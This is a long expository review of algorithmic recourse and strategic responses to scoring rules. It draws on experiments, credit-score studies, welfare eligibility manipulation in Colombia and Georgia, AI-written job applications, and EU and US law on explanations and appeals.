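Applicants can sometimes avoid a crowded institution by going to another. Suppose Anna and Ben are both £1,000 short of approval at one bank, which can approve only one of them. At a second bank, Anna is £3,000 short and Ben is £8,000 short. If Anna takes her cheapest option, the first bank, Ben has to find £8,000 for the second, and together they need £9,000. If Ben goes to the first bank instead, Anna has to find £3,000 and together they need only £4,000.

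In *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025) calculate the best way to match many people with many institutions. They simulate 200 refused people and 15 institutions, with as many places as people, using data on credit and on criminal defendants. The value of a match falls exponentially with the cost of recourse. Their benchmark is the total value if everyone could go to the institution where their cost of recourse is lowest.

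| Arrangement | Credit data | COMPAS data |
|---|---|---|
| Best matching with the original places | 84% | 83% |
| Places moved between institutions at no cost | 100% | 100% |
| Places moved, with a penalty for each change | 95% | 93% |

The 100% follows from the set-up, because a planner with one place per person can put each place where that person wants it. The other figures depend on how quickly the assumed value of a match falls as its cost rises. The simulation also needs a central planner who can direct applicants to institutions and move places between them. That might work for public training schemes, but competing banks would be unlikely to agree to it.

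A planner who maximises total value may neglect people who need large changes. In a separate test on the COMPAS data, Khotanlou and colleagues gave more weight to those who benefited least. This doubled the value of the worst match and reduced the total by only 3.4%.

### Why the results differ

The simulations give people who follow advice very different outcomes, and several don't measure accuracy at all.

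| Simulation | Outcome assigned after following advice | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fokkema and colleagues | Drawn from the estimated chance for the new features | Usually fell, with the rule fixed |
| Altmeyer and colleagues | Always a success | Usually fell for people who had not moved, after retraining |
| Ross and colleagues | None, but training favours approval | Fell by 1 to 10 points before anyone acted |
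| Liu and colleagues | A success only if the person gets a place | Measured against the model's own decisions |
| Jabbari | The usual qualification for the new features | Not reported |
| Fonseca and colleagues, Yang and Zhu, Khotanlou and colleagues | None | Not measured |

Fokkema et al. and Altmeyer et al. both find that recourse can reduce accuracy, but for almost opposite reasons. In Fokkema et al., the rule makes more mistakes because many people who follow the advice still fail. In Altmeyer et al., the model gets worse at judging others because everyone who follows the advice counts as a success.

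None of the studies of competition uses independent outcomes to count false approvals and false refusals. To see what such a count might find, suppose the ten lowest-scoring people to get a place each have a 60% chance of succeeding, and ten refused applicants, each with a 30% chance, raise their scores and overtake them. If the response is compliant, each of these applicants' chance of succeeding rises to 70%.

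| Among these twenty people | Before | After, compliant | After, defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes among the ten with places | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| False approvals | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| False refusals | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| All mistakes | 7 | 9 | 13 |

In the compliant case, the institution selects better people but makes more mistakes, because it has to reject more applicants who would have succeeded. It could correct this only by adding places. In the defiant case, six qualified people are also rejected, but their places go to applicants who are less likely to succeed.

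## Experiments with people

Researchers who simulate recourse must assume how people will respond to it. An experiment can show what people do when they have something to gain. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Kenya in which an app paid 1,557 smartphone owners according to what it predicted about them. Only some of them knew the rule behind the prediction.

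### Getting paid to look rich

When Björkegren and colleagues ran their experiment in Kenya, more than a quarter of adults there had a loan from a digital lender. These lenders score applicants by how they use their phones, and some applicants game the scores. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out which behavior raised a lender's scores, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they gave out cash instead. Their app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including when people called and texted, how full their batteries were, where they went and which apps they used.

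Participants got a new offer each week. In control weeks, the app paid everyone the same amount. In other weeks, it paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings per incoming call (a shilling was worth about one US cent). In the last phase, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings by using their phones like a particular type of person, such as a high earner or someone with an above-median score on an intelligence test.

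A random draw decided which of two rules set each participant's payment and whether she could see the rule. A participant who saw it might read that she would get 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts she sent, minus another 1 for every 10 texts she sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls she made. She could also try out different numbers in a calculator.

Björkegren and colleagues could check every prediction because they knew participants' incomes and test scores from a survey. Calling more friends doesn't raise anyone's income, so almost every response was defiant. The experiment therefore tested gaming, as in the model of Hardt and colleagues, and gave people no real opportunity to improve.

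### How cheap each behaviour is to fake

The weeks that rewarded a single behaviour served to measure how hard it is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by $\Delta$ costs a person $\tfrac12 c\Delta^2$, so each further text or call is a little more trouble than the one before. If the app pays $\beta$ per action, she stops when the next one costs her as much as it earns, which happens at

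$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{c}$$

One can therefore work out $c$ from how much people's behaviour changes at a known rate of pay. These are some of the estimates, with the change that each implies:

| Behaviour | Estimated $c$, in cents | Extra actions per week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
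| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts cost less than calls, and making a call is easier than getting one. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. The average length of a person's calls hardly changed. The estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, each extra cent paid per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.

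People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only 9%, so an institution could not have identified those with high gaming ability by asking about technical skills.

### A rule that allows for the response

A standard linear rule pays $\alpha+\beta^\top x$, with weights that best fit the behaviour $x$ from weeks when nobody had a reason to change it. The "strategy-robust" rule instead fits the behaviour that the rule itself will bring about:

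$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta^\top\left(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is the payment that person $i$ should get, and $C_i$ contains her costs of changing each behaviour. The term $C_i^{-1}\beta$ extends $\beta/c$ above to many behaviours.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming does harm because some people are better at it than others. Take a single behaviour with a variance of 1, for which the best weight without gaming would be $b$, and suppose gaming ability has a variance of $v$ and is unrelated to the behaviour. The part of the average squared error that depends on the weight is then

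$$(b-\beta)^2+\frac{v\,\beta^4}{c^2}$$

At the same weight, a behaviour that is ten times cheaper to change adds a hundred times as much noise. The robust rule for income therefore relies much less on texts than the standard rule does:

| Behaviour | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
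| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that an institution that drops everything easy to fake also loses useful information, and sometimes has nothing left that predicts the outcome. They also simulated retraining the standard rule repeatedly. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When the outcome was intelligence, it eventually did worse than if it had never been retrained.

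Few institutions will run a months-long experiment to measure these costs, but rough guesses may be enough. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, most of them American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, a rule for income built on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the predicted benefit of the robust rule. For intelligence, where there was little to gain, the guesses didn't help. The income result fits the earlier test on spam by Hardt and colleagues, in which using very inaccurate costs still worked better than ignoring gaming.

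### What disclosure costs

The main results combine all the types of person that the app predicted. The error is the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, calculated | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rule by 23% and that of the robust rule by 11%. An institution that switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one would increase its error by 9.3% (about 8% in the 2020 version of the paper). When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference.

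The percentages also depend on the measure of error. Both rules aim to minimise squared error, and by that measure disclosure increases error by roughly 50% and 20% instead of 23% and 9%.

There is reason to think that the loss from disclosure is usually smaller than in this experiment. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose what to predict partly by looking for cases in which the two rules differed, and that such cases tend to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly selected ones.

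The appendix also repeats the comparison for people whom the app had never paid separately for any of the behaviours in the rule. Among them, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did not make it less accurate. The $5.12 figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of $0.45, and may be a fluke. The robust rule was still more accurate, with an error of $4.11 when disclosed. The evidence that the robust rule performs better under disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that disclosure increases error by any particular amount.

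The app also predicted income poorly. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even an ungamed rule had an error only about 1% lower than if the app had paid everyone the same amount. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by about 3.5%, enough to wipe out that advantage, although this increase could easily be due to chance. A lender with better data could lose more accuracy to gaming, but it would also have a wider choice of behaviours that are hard to fake.

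Payments rose smoothly with the predicted value, and nobody was approved or refused. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about false approvals, false refusals or people who gather just above a cutoff.

### Hiding a television

Participants in Kenya had to send real texts and make real calls, but some institutions rely on what people tell them. Governments that can't observe income often decide who gets aid by asking about possessions. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia (Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. The question led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, in order to look poorer.

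Denying that one owns a television is about as easy as gaming gets, and it doesn't change the household's wealth. Suppose 30 of 100 households own a television and none of those 30 qualifies for aid. With under-reporting of 16%, about 25 admit to owning one and five get aid by mistake if the rule uses only this answer. Those mistakes are a real loss, but models in which everyone games the rule whenever they benefit would have predicted far more lying.

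Without changing its rule, the institution can make this kind of gaming harder by having officials visit homes to check for a television. This works only if the officials are honest, which was a problem with Colombia's poverty score.

### People who misread the rule

In Kenya, people who could not see the rule were bad at guessing it. Across all the offers with a secret rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when the rule was disclosed. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner, participants who had to guess made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

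This explains why secrecy protected the rule so well. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, bad guesses hurt the bank because they left qualified applicants below its cutoff, but the Kenyan payments had no cutoff.

People can misread a rule even when they have seen it. Ebrahimi and colleagues model applicants who know which features count but misjudge how much. They borrow a formula from research on how people distort probabilities:

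$$p(z)=\exp\left(-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}\right)$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no distortion, and lower values mean more distortion. If a rule has two features with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, an applicant perceives the first weight as $p(0.8)\approx0.62$ and the second as the remaining 0.38, so she underestimates the difference in how much the two features matter.

To test whether people make this mistake, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave participants a limited budget for improving the features that an AI decision assistant used. The cost of improving each feature rose in three steps, so the best plan was to spread the money over several features. Participants tended to underestimate the weight of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one. The mistake grew when the assistant's rule had more features or more unequal weights. When the weights were similar,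 some people spent too much on whichever feature started lowest.

Such mistakes may hurt an institution as well as help it. People who misread the rule are worse at gaming it, but qualified applicants misread it too. Suppose a company adds two test scores, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, and requires a total of 60, while applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Applicant | First test | Second test | Actual score | Score she believes she has | What she does | Decision |
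|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 50 | 80 | 56 | 62 | Nothing | Refused |
| Diana | 60 | 40 | 56 | 52 | Tries to gain 8 points | Approved |

If Clara and Diana had both understood the rule, each would have gained the four points she needed and the company would have approved both. Suppose Clara is qualified, Diana is not, and neither becomes more qualified by raising her marks. The company would then have made one mistake, approving Diana. Because they misread the rule, it makes two mistakes, approving Diana and refusing Clara. If instead only Diana is qualified, the misreading helps the company, which makes no mistakes.

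An applicant can also try to qualify and fail. Someone with 55 on the first test and 60 on the second also has an actual score of 56, but she believes it is 57. If she makes the smallest change she thinks is enough, her actual score rises to about 59 and the company refuses her.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use their own numerical example to show that the harmful combination can outweigh the helpful one. The user study supports their assumption about how people misjudge weights, but they derive the institution's loss from their model. How often that loss would occur depends on whether qualified people tend to be strong on the features that applicants overrate, as Clara is.

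The finding affects which kind of explanation an institution should give. Many explanation tools report how important each feature was, which is the information participants misjudged. A counterfactual explanation gives target values instead, so Clara would learn that she needs 55 on the first test and could not wrongly believe she had already passed. It would help Diana just as much, because she would no longer waste effort overshooting her target.

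### Borrowers who learn their credit score

Outside the laboratory, people can respond to a score by doing what it is supposed to predict. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) studied this in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. Many American lenders use FICO credit scores, whose inputs include a person's debts, payment history and applications for new credit.

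In June 2015, Sallie Mae began to show customers their credit score on its website, along with two reasons for it, such as a missed payment or a short credit history. Every customer could view the page, but many probably didn't know about it. Homonoff and colleagues randomly chose about 90% of customers to receive a quarterly email that linked to the page but did not contain the score.

| After one year | Effect of being sent the emails | Estimated effect of looking because of the emails |
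|---|---|---|
| Had looked at the score at least once | Up 8 percentage points, to 32% | |
| Had a payment at least 30 days late | Down 0.7 percentage points | Down 9.0 percentage points |
| Average FICO score | Up 0.7 points | Up 8.2 points |
| Counted as a "subprime" (high-risk) borrower | Down 0.4 percentage points | Down 5.1 percentage points |

Sending the emails had a small effect. For every 1,000 people who got them, seven fewer had a late payment, a relative fall of about 4%. But an email costs almost nothing, fewer than half of the recipients ever opened one, and the effects largely lasted for the two years of the study.

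The last column shows the effect on the extra 8% of people who looked at their score, assuming the whole effect came from them. A fall of 0.7 points overall then means a fall of about 9 points among them. For comparison, a person's score rises by 10 to 15 points when a past bankruptcy disappears from her file. The 9-point estimate is right only if the emails changed behaviour solely by getting people to look, but an email from a lender may also remind people to pay. Homonoff and colleagues found that people whose emails stopped after three quarters were doing just as well a year later. People are therefore unlikely to have needed constant reminding, but the early emails could still have worked partly as reminders.

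It also made no difference whether the email mentioned the economic consequences of a bad score or the good habits of other borrowers. In a later survey, which only a small share of the customers answered, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but they were no better at saying which actions would raise it. So the borrowers who changed their behaviour seem to have done so because they had learned what their score was, not because they had learned how to raise it.

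This is the best evidence here that information about a score can lead to improvement. A late payment lowers a person's score and is also a small instance of what lenders want to avoid. Someone who starts paying on time therefore changes the outcome as well as the prediction, whereas a Kenyan participant who sent fewer texts changed only the prediction. Paying on time is also hard to fake, although a borrower could manage it for a while by running up debt elsewhere.

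These results do not show that the score stayed as accurate as before. Suppose that 10% of ordinary borrowers with a score of 660 later default. If borrowers who reached 660 after seeing their score also default 10% of the time, their response was compliant and the score is as accurate for them as for other borrowers. If 13% of them default, some of the gain was cosmetic, and if only 7% do, the score understates their creditworthiness. Homonoff and colleagues measured how the emails changed payments and scores, but did not test whether the score predicted default less well afterwards. Researchers could test this by comparing later defaults among people with the same score who had and had not received the emails.

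### What a trial of recourse would have to measure

The experiments found more gaming when a behaviour was easier to fake. Some Indonesian households denied owning a television, which took no effort. Kenyans changed how many texts they sent much more readily than how many calls they received. American borrowers, whose credit scores depend heavily on whether they pay their debts, paid more of them on time. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiments differed in many other ways. For instance, Sallie Mae offered its customers no reward, and nobody told them about any shortcuts.

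None of these experiments compared error rates with and without individual recourse advice. The Kenyan participants who saw the rule learned how much each call or text was worth, but they weren't told the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Sallie Mae's customers got two reasons for their score, but no target. Advice that named a target would probably get a stronger response than either kind of information, and it would send people to the decision boundary, where the extra mistakes occur according to the theorems of Fokkema and colleagues.

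A bank could run such a trial by giving advice to a random half of the people it refuses. Suppose 1,000 people get advice, 300 follow it and the bank lends to all 300. If 20% of the 300 would have repaid without changing anything, the advice reduces the number of mistakes only if more than 80% repay after following it.

The bank would soon learn how many of the 300 repay. The 20% is harder to measure, because the bank normally doesn't lend to people it refuses. It would have to approve some of them at random, including people in the half that got no advice. If it lent to 400 such people and 20% repaid, it would know the true share to within about four percentage points, but 320 people would have defaulted.

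Credit records are a cheaper substitute. Homonoff and colleagues used a credit bureau's files, which show how people pay all their lenders. A bank could use such files to check whether the applicants it refused, some given advice and some not, fall behind on their other debts. This would show whether the advice had made them more reliable borrowers or had only raised their scores, though not whether they would have repaid the loan they were refused.

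## Evidence from scoring systems in use

Few institutions run trials like these, but many keep records that researchers can later use to detect how people responded to a rule. The records cover far more people than an experiment could, and those people had real benefits, loans or jobs at stake. But people weren't randomly assigned to face the rule, so researchers have to estimate what the scores would have been if nobody had responded.

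### Signs of a response

The number of people at each score normally changes gradually from one score to the next. If unusually many people have scores just good enough for approval and unusually few just miss it, some of them have probably moved across the cutoff. Economists call this bunching. They estimate its size by fitting a smooth curve to the number of people at scores further from the cutoff, then comparing that curve with the actual numbers close to it.

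Bunching at a cutoff doesn't show who changed the scores. In New York's high school exams, for instance, teachers changed them. If bunching begins soon after a formula leaks, and doesn't appear in surveys where nobody gains from a good score, people have probably used the formula to manipulate the scores.

To find out whether the rule has become less accurate, one also needs to know what happened to people later. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least 60 points. It expects 1,000 borrowers with exactly 60 points and a default rate of 20% among them, but it finds 1,400 and a default rate of 26%. If the original 1,000 still default at the usual rate, the rate among the 400 newcomers is

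$$\frac{1400\times 0.26-1000\times 0.20}{400}=0.41$$

If the newcomers previously had scores at which 45% of people default, their response was almost entirely defiant. Researchers who study welfare programmes can rarely do this calculation, because the score is often their only measure of each family's need.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia introduced a score called SISBEN to decide which families were poor enough for public help. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) uses SISBEN records that municipalities collected on about 18 million people in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. Interviewers asked about each family's home, utilities, education, income and members. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied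 the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Until then, the distribution of scores had no significant break at 47. A sharp break appeared in 1998, with far more people scoring just below 47 than just above it, and by 2001 the break had nearly doubled in size.

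Camacho and Conover tested explanations other than manipulation. They applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not decide who got benefits, and found no break at 47. They also found no break when they counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. The break began in 1998 and lay exactly at the eligibility threshold, so a recession in 1999 could not have caused it, though it might have lowered scores in general.

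Officials seem to have done much of the manipulation. In one municipality, the records show that about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on a single day and all scored 31. Their answers about schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker handled all the interviews. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families' answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey.

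The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered a score had usually changed the answers and not just the total. Some families also cheated, reportedly by hiding possessions or borrowing each other's children for the interview, but this is unlikely to explain why thousands of strangers had the same recorded answers.

Elections gave officials a motive to lower scores. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's next candidate. At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections, most clearly in 1997. Once people understood that they needed a low score, the break at 47 tended to be larger in places where the previous mayoral race had been closer. The relationship is modest and rests on only 132 observations. However, it appears in the six months before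 an election but not in the six months before that or in the previous year, as one would expect if politicians were trading low scores for votes.

By a rough estimate, officials and families lowered the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This manipulation cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. If everyone entitled to help also scored below the line, about one in four people below it was a false approval. Many of those falsely approved were still very poor, since people with a score of 47 lived on about $49 a month each. Camacho and Conover accept that the manipulation may have done some good if it helped people in real need, but they doubt that it did if politicians chose whom to help based on how people voted.

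In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept its scoring formula secret. According to a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that Camacho and Conover cite, people manipulated this version too. Secrecy probably protects a poverty score less than it protected the rules in the Kenyan experiment, because anyone can guess that owning less makes a family look poorer.

### Households in Georgia

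Households in Georgia responded to the scoring system used by the country's Targeted Social Assistance programme. The programme scores families after an interview, and monthly payments fall in steps as the score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000 points. In 2019 a couple with two children got 220 lari a month just below that line and 100 lari just above it. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new interview after a year.

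McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, compared households' first and final scores. The first scores showed no bunching, but the final ones bunched just below the cutoff of 65,000. About 10% of households just below the cutoff had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30% of those just above it. Reassessments that the agency started, for example after a birth or death, showed no such jump.

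The first scores also made it possible to test the bunching method. A smooth curve fitted to the final scores implies that 13% of the households expected just above the line were missing. Using the first scores as the baseline gives 11%, and measuring successful requests directly gives 12%. The usual method, which uses only the final scores, therefore seems to work well here.

The households that asked because they were just above the line were poorer and more often rural than others with similar scores. They were 24% more likely to own livestock and 59% more likely to own a car or tractor. At the second interview, they often reported that they no longer had livestock, but their land and housing quality had hardly changed. McConnell and Millán-Quijano conclude that households hid or sold what they could easily move.

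The study treats every request for a new interview as an attempt at manipulation, but honest requests could produce a similar pattern. Because interviews are imprecise, a household just above the line that is interviewed again is about as likely to score lower as higher, even if it tells the truth both times. With 30% of households asking, about 15% would then drop below the line by chance. Few households just below the line would move the other way, because they have less reason to ask. The missing livestock is better evidence of manipulation, but a family that did lose its cows also has a good reason to ask for a new interview.

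The consequences are hard to measure for a similar reason. Women in households that had asked were more likely to have a formal job later. McConnell and Millán-Quijano argue that this was mainly true after failed requests, because successful ones made work less necessary, but the estimates are too imprecise to support that. The share of women with a job in every period rose by 38 percentage points after failed requests (standard error 16) and by 30 points after successful ones (standard error 21). In a smaller survey, households that had asked spent about 88 lari a month more on their children, mostly on clothes, with no sign of higher spending on alcohol or tobacco.

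Successful requests cost the government about 109,000 lari a month, a quarter of what it had first paid to households with scores between 65,000 and 70,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano call this a lower bound because it leaves out lost taxes, but the figure also counts genuine corrections as losses. They would keep new interviews, since poor households need a way to correct mistakes. They suggest replacing the large step at 65,000 with several small ones, so that a slightly lower score would raise a household's payment by less.

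The Georgian case also shows why recourse in the usual sense doesn't suit benefits for the poor. A refused borrower who follows good advice becomes more likely to repay, but a refused family that follows advice on how to qualify becomes poorer, for example by selling its cows or giving up work. An agency would have no reason to recommend this, so the useful options for such a family are to correct its record or appeal.

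### Renting a credit history

Americans can let another person use their credit card as an "authorized user", who isn't liable for the debt. The card's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they were added. A federal rule requires lenders to consider such accounts when the two people are married. It dates from the 1970s, when women complained that banks recorded joint accounts only in the husband's name. Because lenders generally report all authorized users without stating which are spouses, credit scores traditionally counted every such account in full.

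In 2007, companies began to sell authorized-user status on credit card accounts. A customer paid to join a stranger's account, and the stranger got part of the fee. The customer never received a card or the account number. Buying a better score this way does not make someone more likely to repay a loan, so the response is purely defiant.

In *Credit Where None is Due?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) estimated how much renting someone else's account history could raise a person's credit score. The three Federal Reserve researchers added an account from 1987, with a $15,000 limit and a perfect payment history, to each of 232,467 credit records from 2003. They then recalculated the scores with their own model, which ranks people from 0 to 100. The average gain was 6.9 points, but people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4. The added account made up for a short record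 much better than for a bad one. Half of subprime borrowers with no more than two accounts of their own moved up to a better risk category, while only about 8% of subprime borrowers with at least two recent late payments moved up to the next one.

These figures are close to the maximum gain, because few accounts for sale would have been as good. They also don't measure how many people bought accounts, which can't be determined from credit records. Avery and colleagues mention a report by the rating agency Fitch that found authorized-user accounts on the records of people who had high scores but defaulted on their mortgages. This is weak evidence of harm, since more than a third of the people in the Federal Reserve's data had such an account.

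Score makers could have ignored authorized-user accounts, and some did. According to the trade news site insideARM, Equifax, a large American credit bureau, stressed that neither its own score nor VantageScore, another commercial credit score, had ever counted them. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that its next version would also leave them out, but reversed that decision in July 2008. Fair Isaac (2008) estimated that more than 50 million people were legitimate authorized users, and said it had found a way to count their accounts while limiting the effect of tampering. The new version gave authorized-user accounts less weight.

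The Federal Reserve's test suggests that leaving out authorized-user accounts would have reduced accuracy only slightly. On a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones, the model scored 57.1 with the accounts and 57.0 without them. The loss was generally larger for people with short credit records, about whom lenders know least. The data come from before the trade in these accounts began, so the test measures their predictive value when almost nobody was renting them. Fair Isaac's solution fits the theory of gaming fairly well, since a feature that some people fake should usually get a lower weight, but not necessarily zero.

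### Applications written by AI

None of these studies measured whether the link between score and outcome weakened, but a study of hiring did. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers read the proposals themselves, so no automated rule made the decisions, but the proposals served the same purpose as a feature in a score. According to an article from the Tuck School of Business, where Galdin works, an employer could get around 60 applications within minutes and had little other information for judging them.

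Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. They compared the time before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with a period from March 2024. By then, Freelancer.com had its own tool that wrote proposals at the click of a button.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's tool) |
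| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a one-standard-deviation better grade | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among people hired | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, a proposal tailored to the job showed that the applicant had made some effort, though people spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job description and writing their proposal. Those who spent longer wrote better proposals and, if hired, did better work. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, the better ones tended to come from people who had spent less time.

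The time applicants spent on their applications predicted good work almost as well as before. The differences between applicants therefore still mattered, but employers had lost one way to identify them. This counts against another possible explanation, that AI also helped weak programmers do the work and so made it matter less whom an employer hired.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modelling the pre-ChatGPT market and simulating it without proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of applicants were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information, whereas real employers still gave them some weight in 2024. Able applicants lose out partly because they tend to need higher pay, which puts them at a disadvantage when applicants can compete only on price. Employers hire worse workers but pay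 about 5% less, and on balance are no worse off. Applicants lose about 4% of what they gain from the market.

Two other studies find that AI improves weaker applicants' letters most, but they differ on whether better letters win more interest from employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the writing tool on Freelancer.com made employers more likely to reply. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved cover letters but did not lead to more interviews, because it improved standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Both results are compatible with Galdin and Silbert's, because a tool can help the people who use it while making everyone's letters less informative.

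In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of a podcast on empiricrafting, the economist Bo Cowgill explains that whether AI makes applications less informative depends on who gains most from it. Applications from weak and strong applicants become harder to tell apart if weak applicants gain most, but the differences can become clearer if strong applicants use AI better.

### From leaked rules to advice

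None of these institutions told refused applicants what to change. Applicants got help from officials who wanted votes, brokers who wanted fees, or software that produced a better text. Whoever provided the help lost nothing if the applicant later defaulted or did poor work. A bank loses money when a borrower defaults, so it has a reason to choose its advice more carefully. Careful advice would therefore probably cause less gaming than occurred in these cases.

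These cases are better evidence about the effects of careless advice. A program that searches for the easiest change to a credit record might well recommend becoming an authorized user on an old account, unless someone had ruled this out. The bank would then be recommending for free the tactic that brokers sold. The Colombian case suggests that people could respond quickly, since the break in scores at 47 appeared within about a year of the pamphlet.

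The cases can't show how often people respond to advice by improving, partly because researchers tend to study conspicuous things, such as an unnaturally sharp drop in a distribution or a trade in credit histories, rather than borrowers who gradually pay off their debts.

Bunching would also be a poor warning sign for an institution that offers recourse, because people who follow the advice that takes the least effort gather at the decision boundary even if they all comply. The institution would have to look at outcomes instead. Unlike outside researchers, it knows whom it advised and what their old scores were, so it can compare their later defaults with those of other people at both the old and the new score.

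## Legal rights to reasons, correction and appeal

An institution can make that comparison only if it gives advice, and the law seldom requires institutions to give any. European and American law mostly entitles a rejected applicant to reasons, correction of her record or review by a person. None of the laws in the table requires an institution to tell her what to change and to approve her if she changes it.

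| Law | Reasons | Correction of data | Review by a person | Approval after a stated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes, in most such cases | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Yes, for some high-risk systems | No | No | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Main factors behind a credit score | Yes | No | No |
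| Medicare Advantage rules (US) | Yes | Through the appeal | Yes | No |

### Access, correction and review in the EU

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a refused applicant to a copy of the data that an organisation holds about her and, if it makes automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 16 lets her have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed. Aisha, whose bank had an outdated debt ratio on file, could use Article 15 to find the mistake and Article 16 to have it corrected. Article 16 doesn't oblige the bank to decide again, so she may still have to reapply or contest the refusal.

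Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human review the decision, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The reviewer may still uphold the original decision.

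Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau. In a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract, as the legal news site Mondaq explains. The ruling largely closed a gap in which the bureau could argue that it only supplied a number, and the lender that a member of staff made the final decision.

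### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much an organisation has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit standing was very good.

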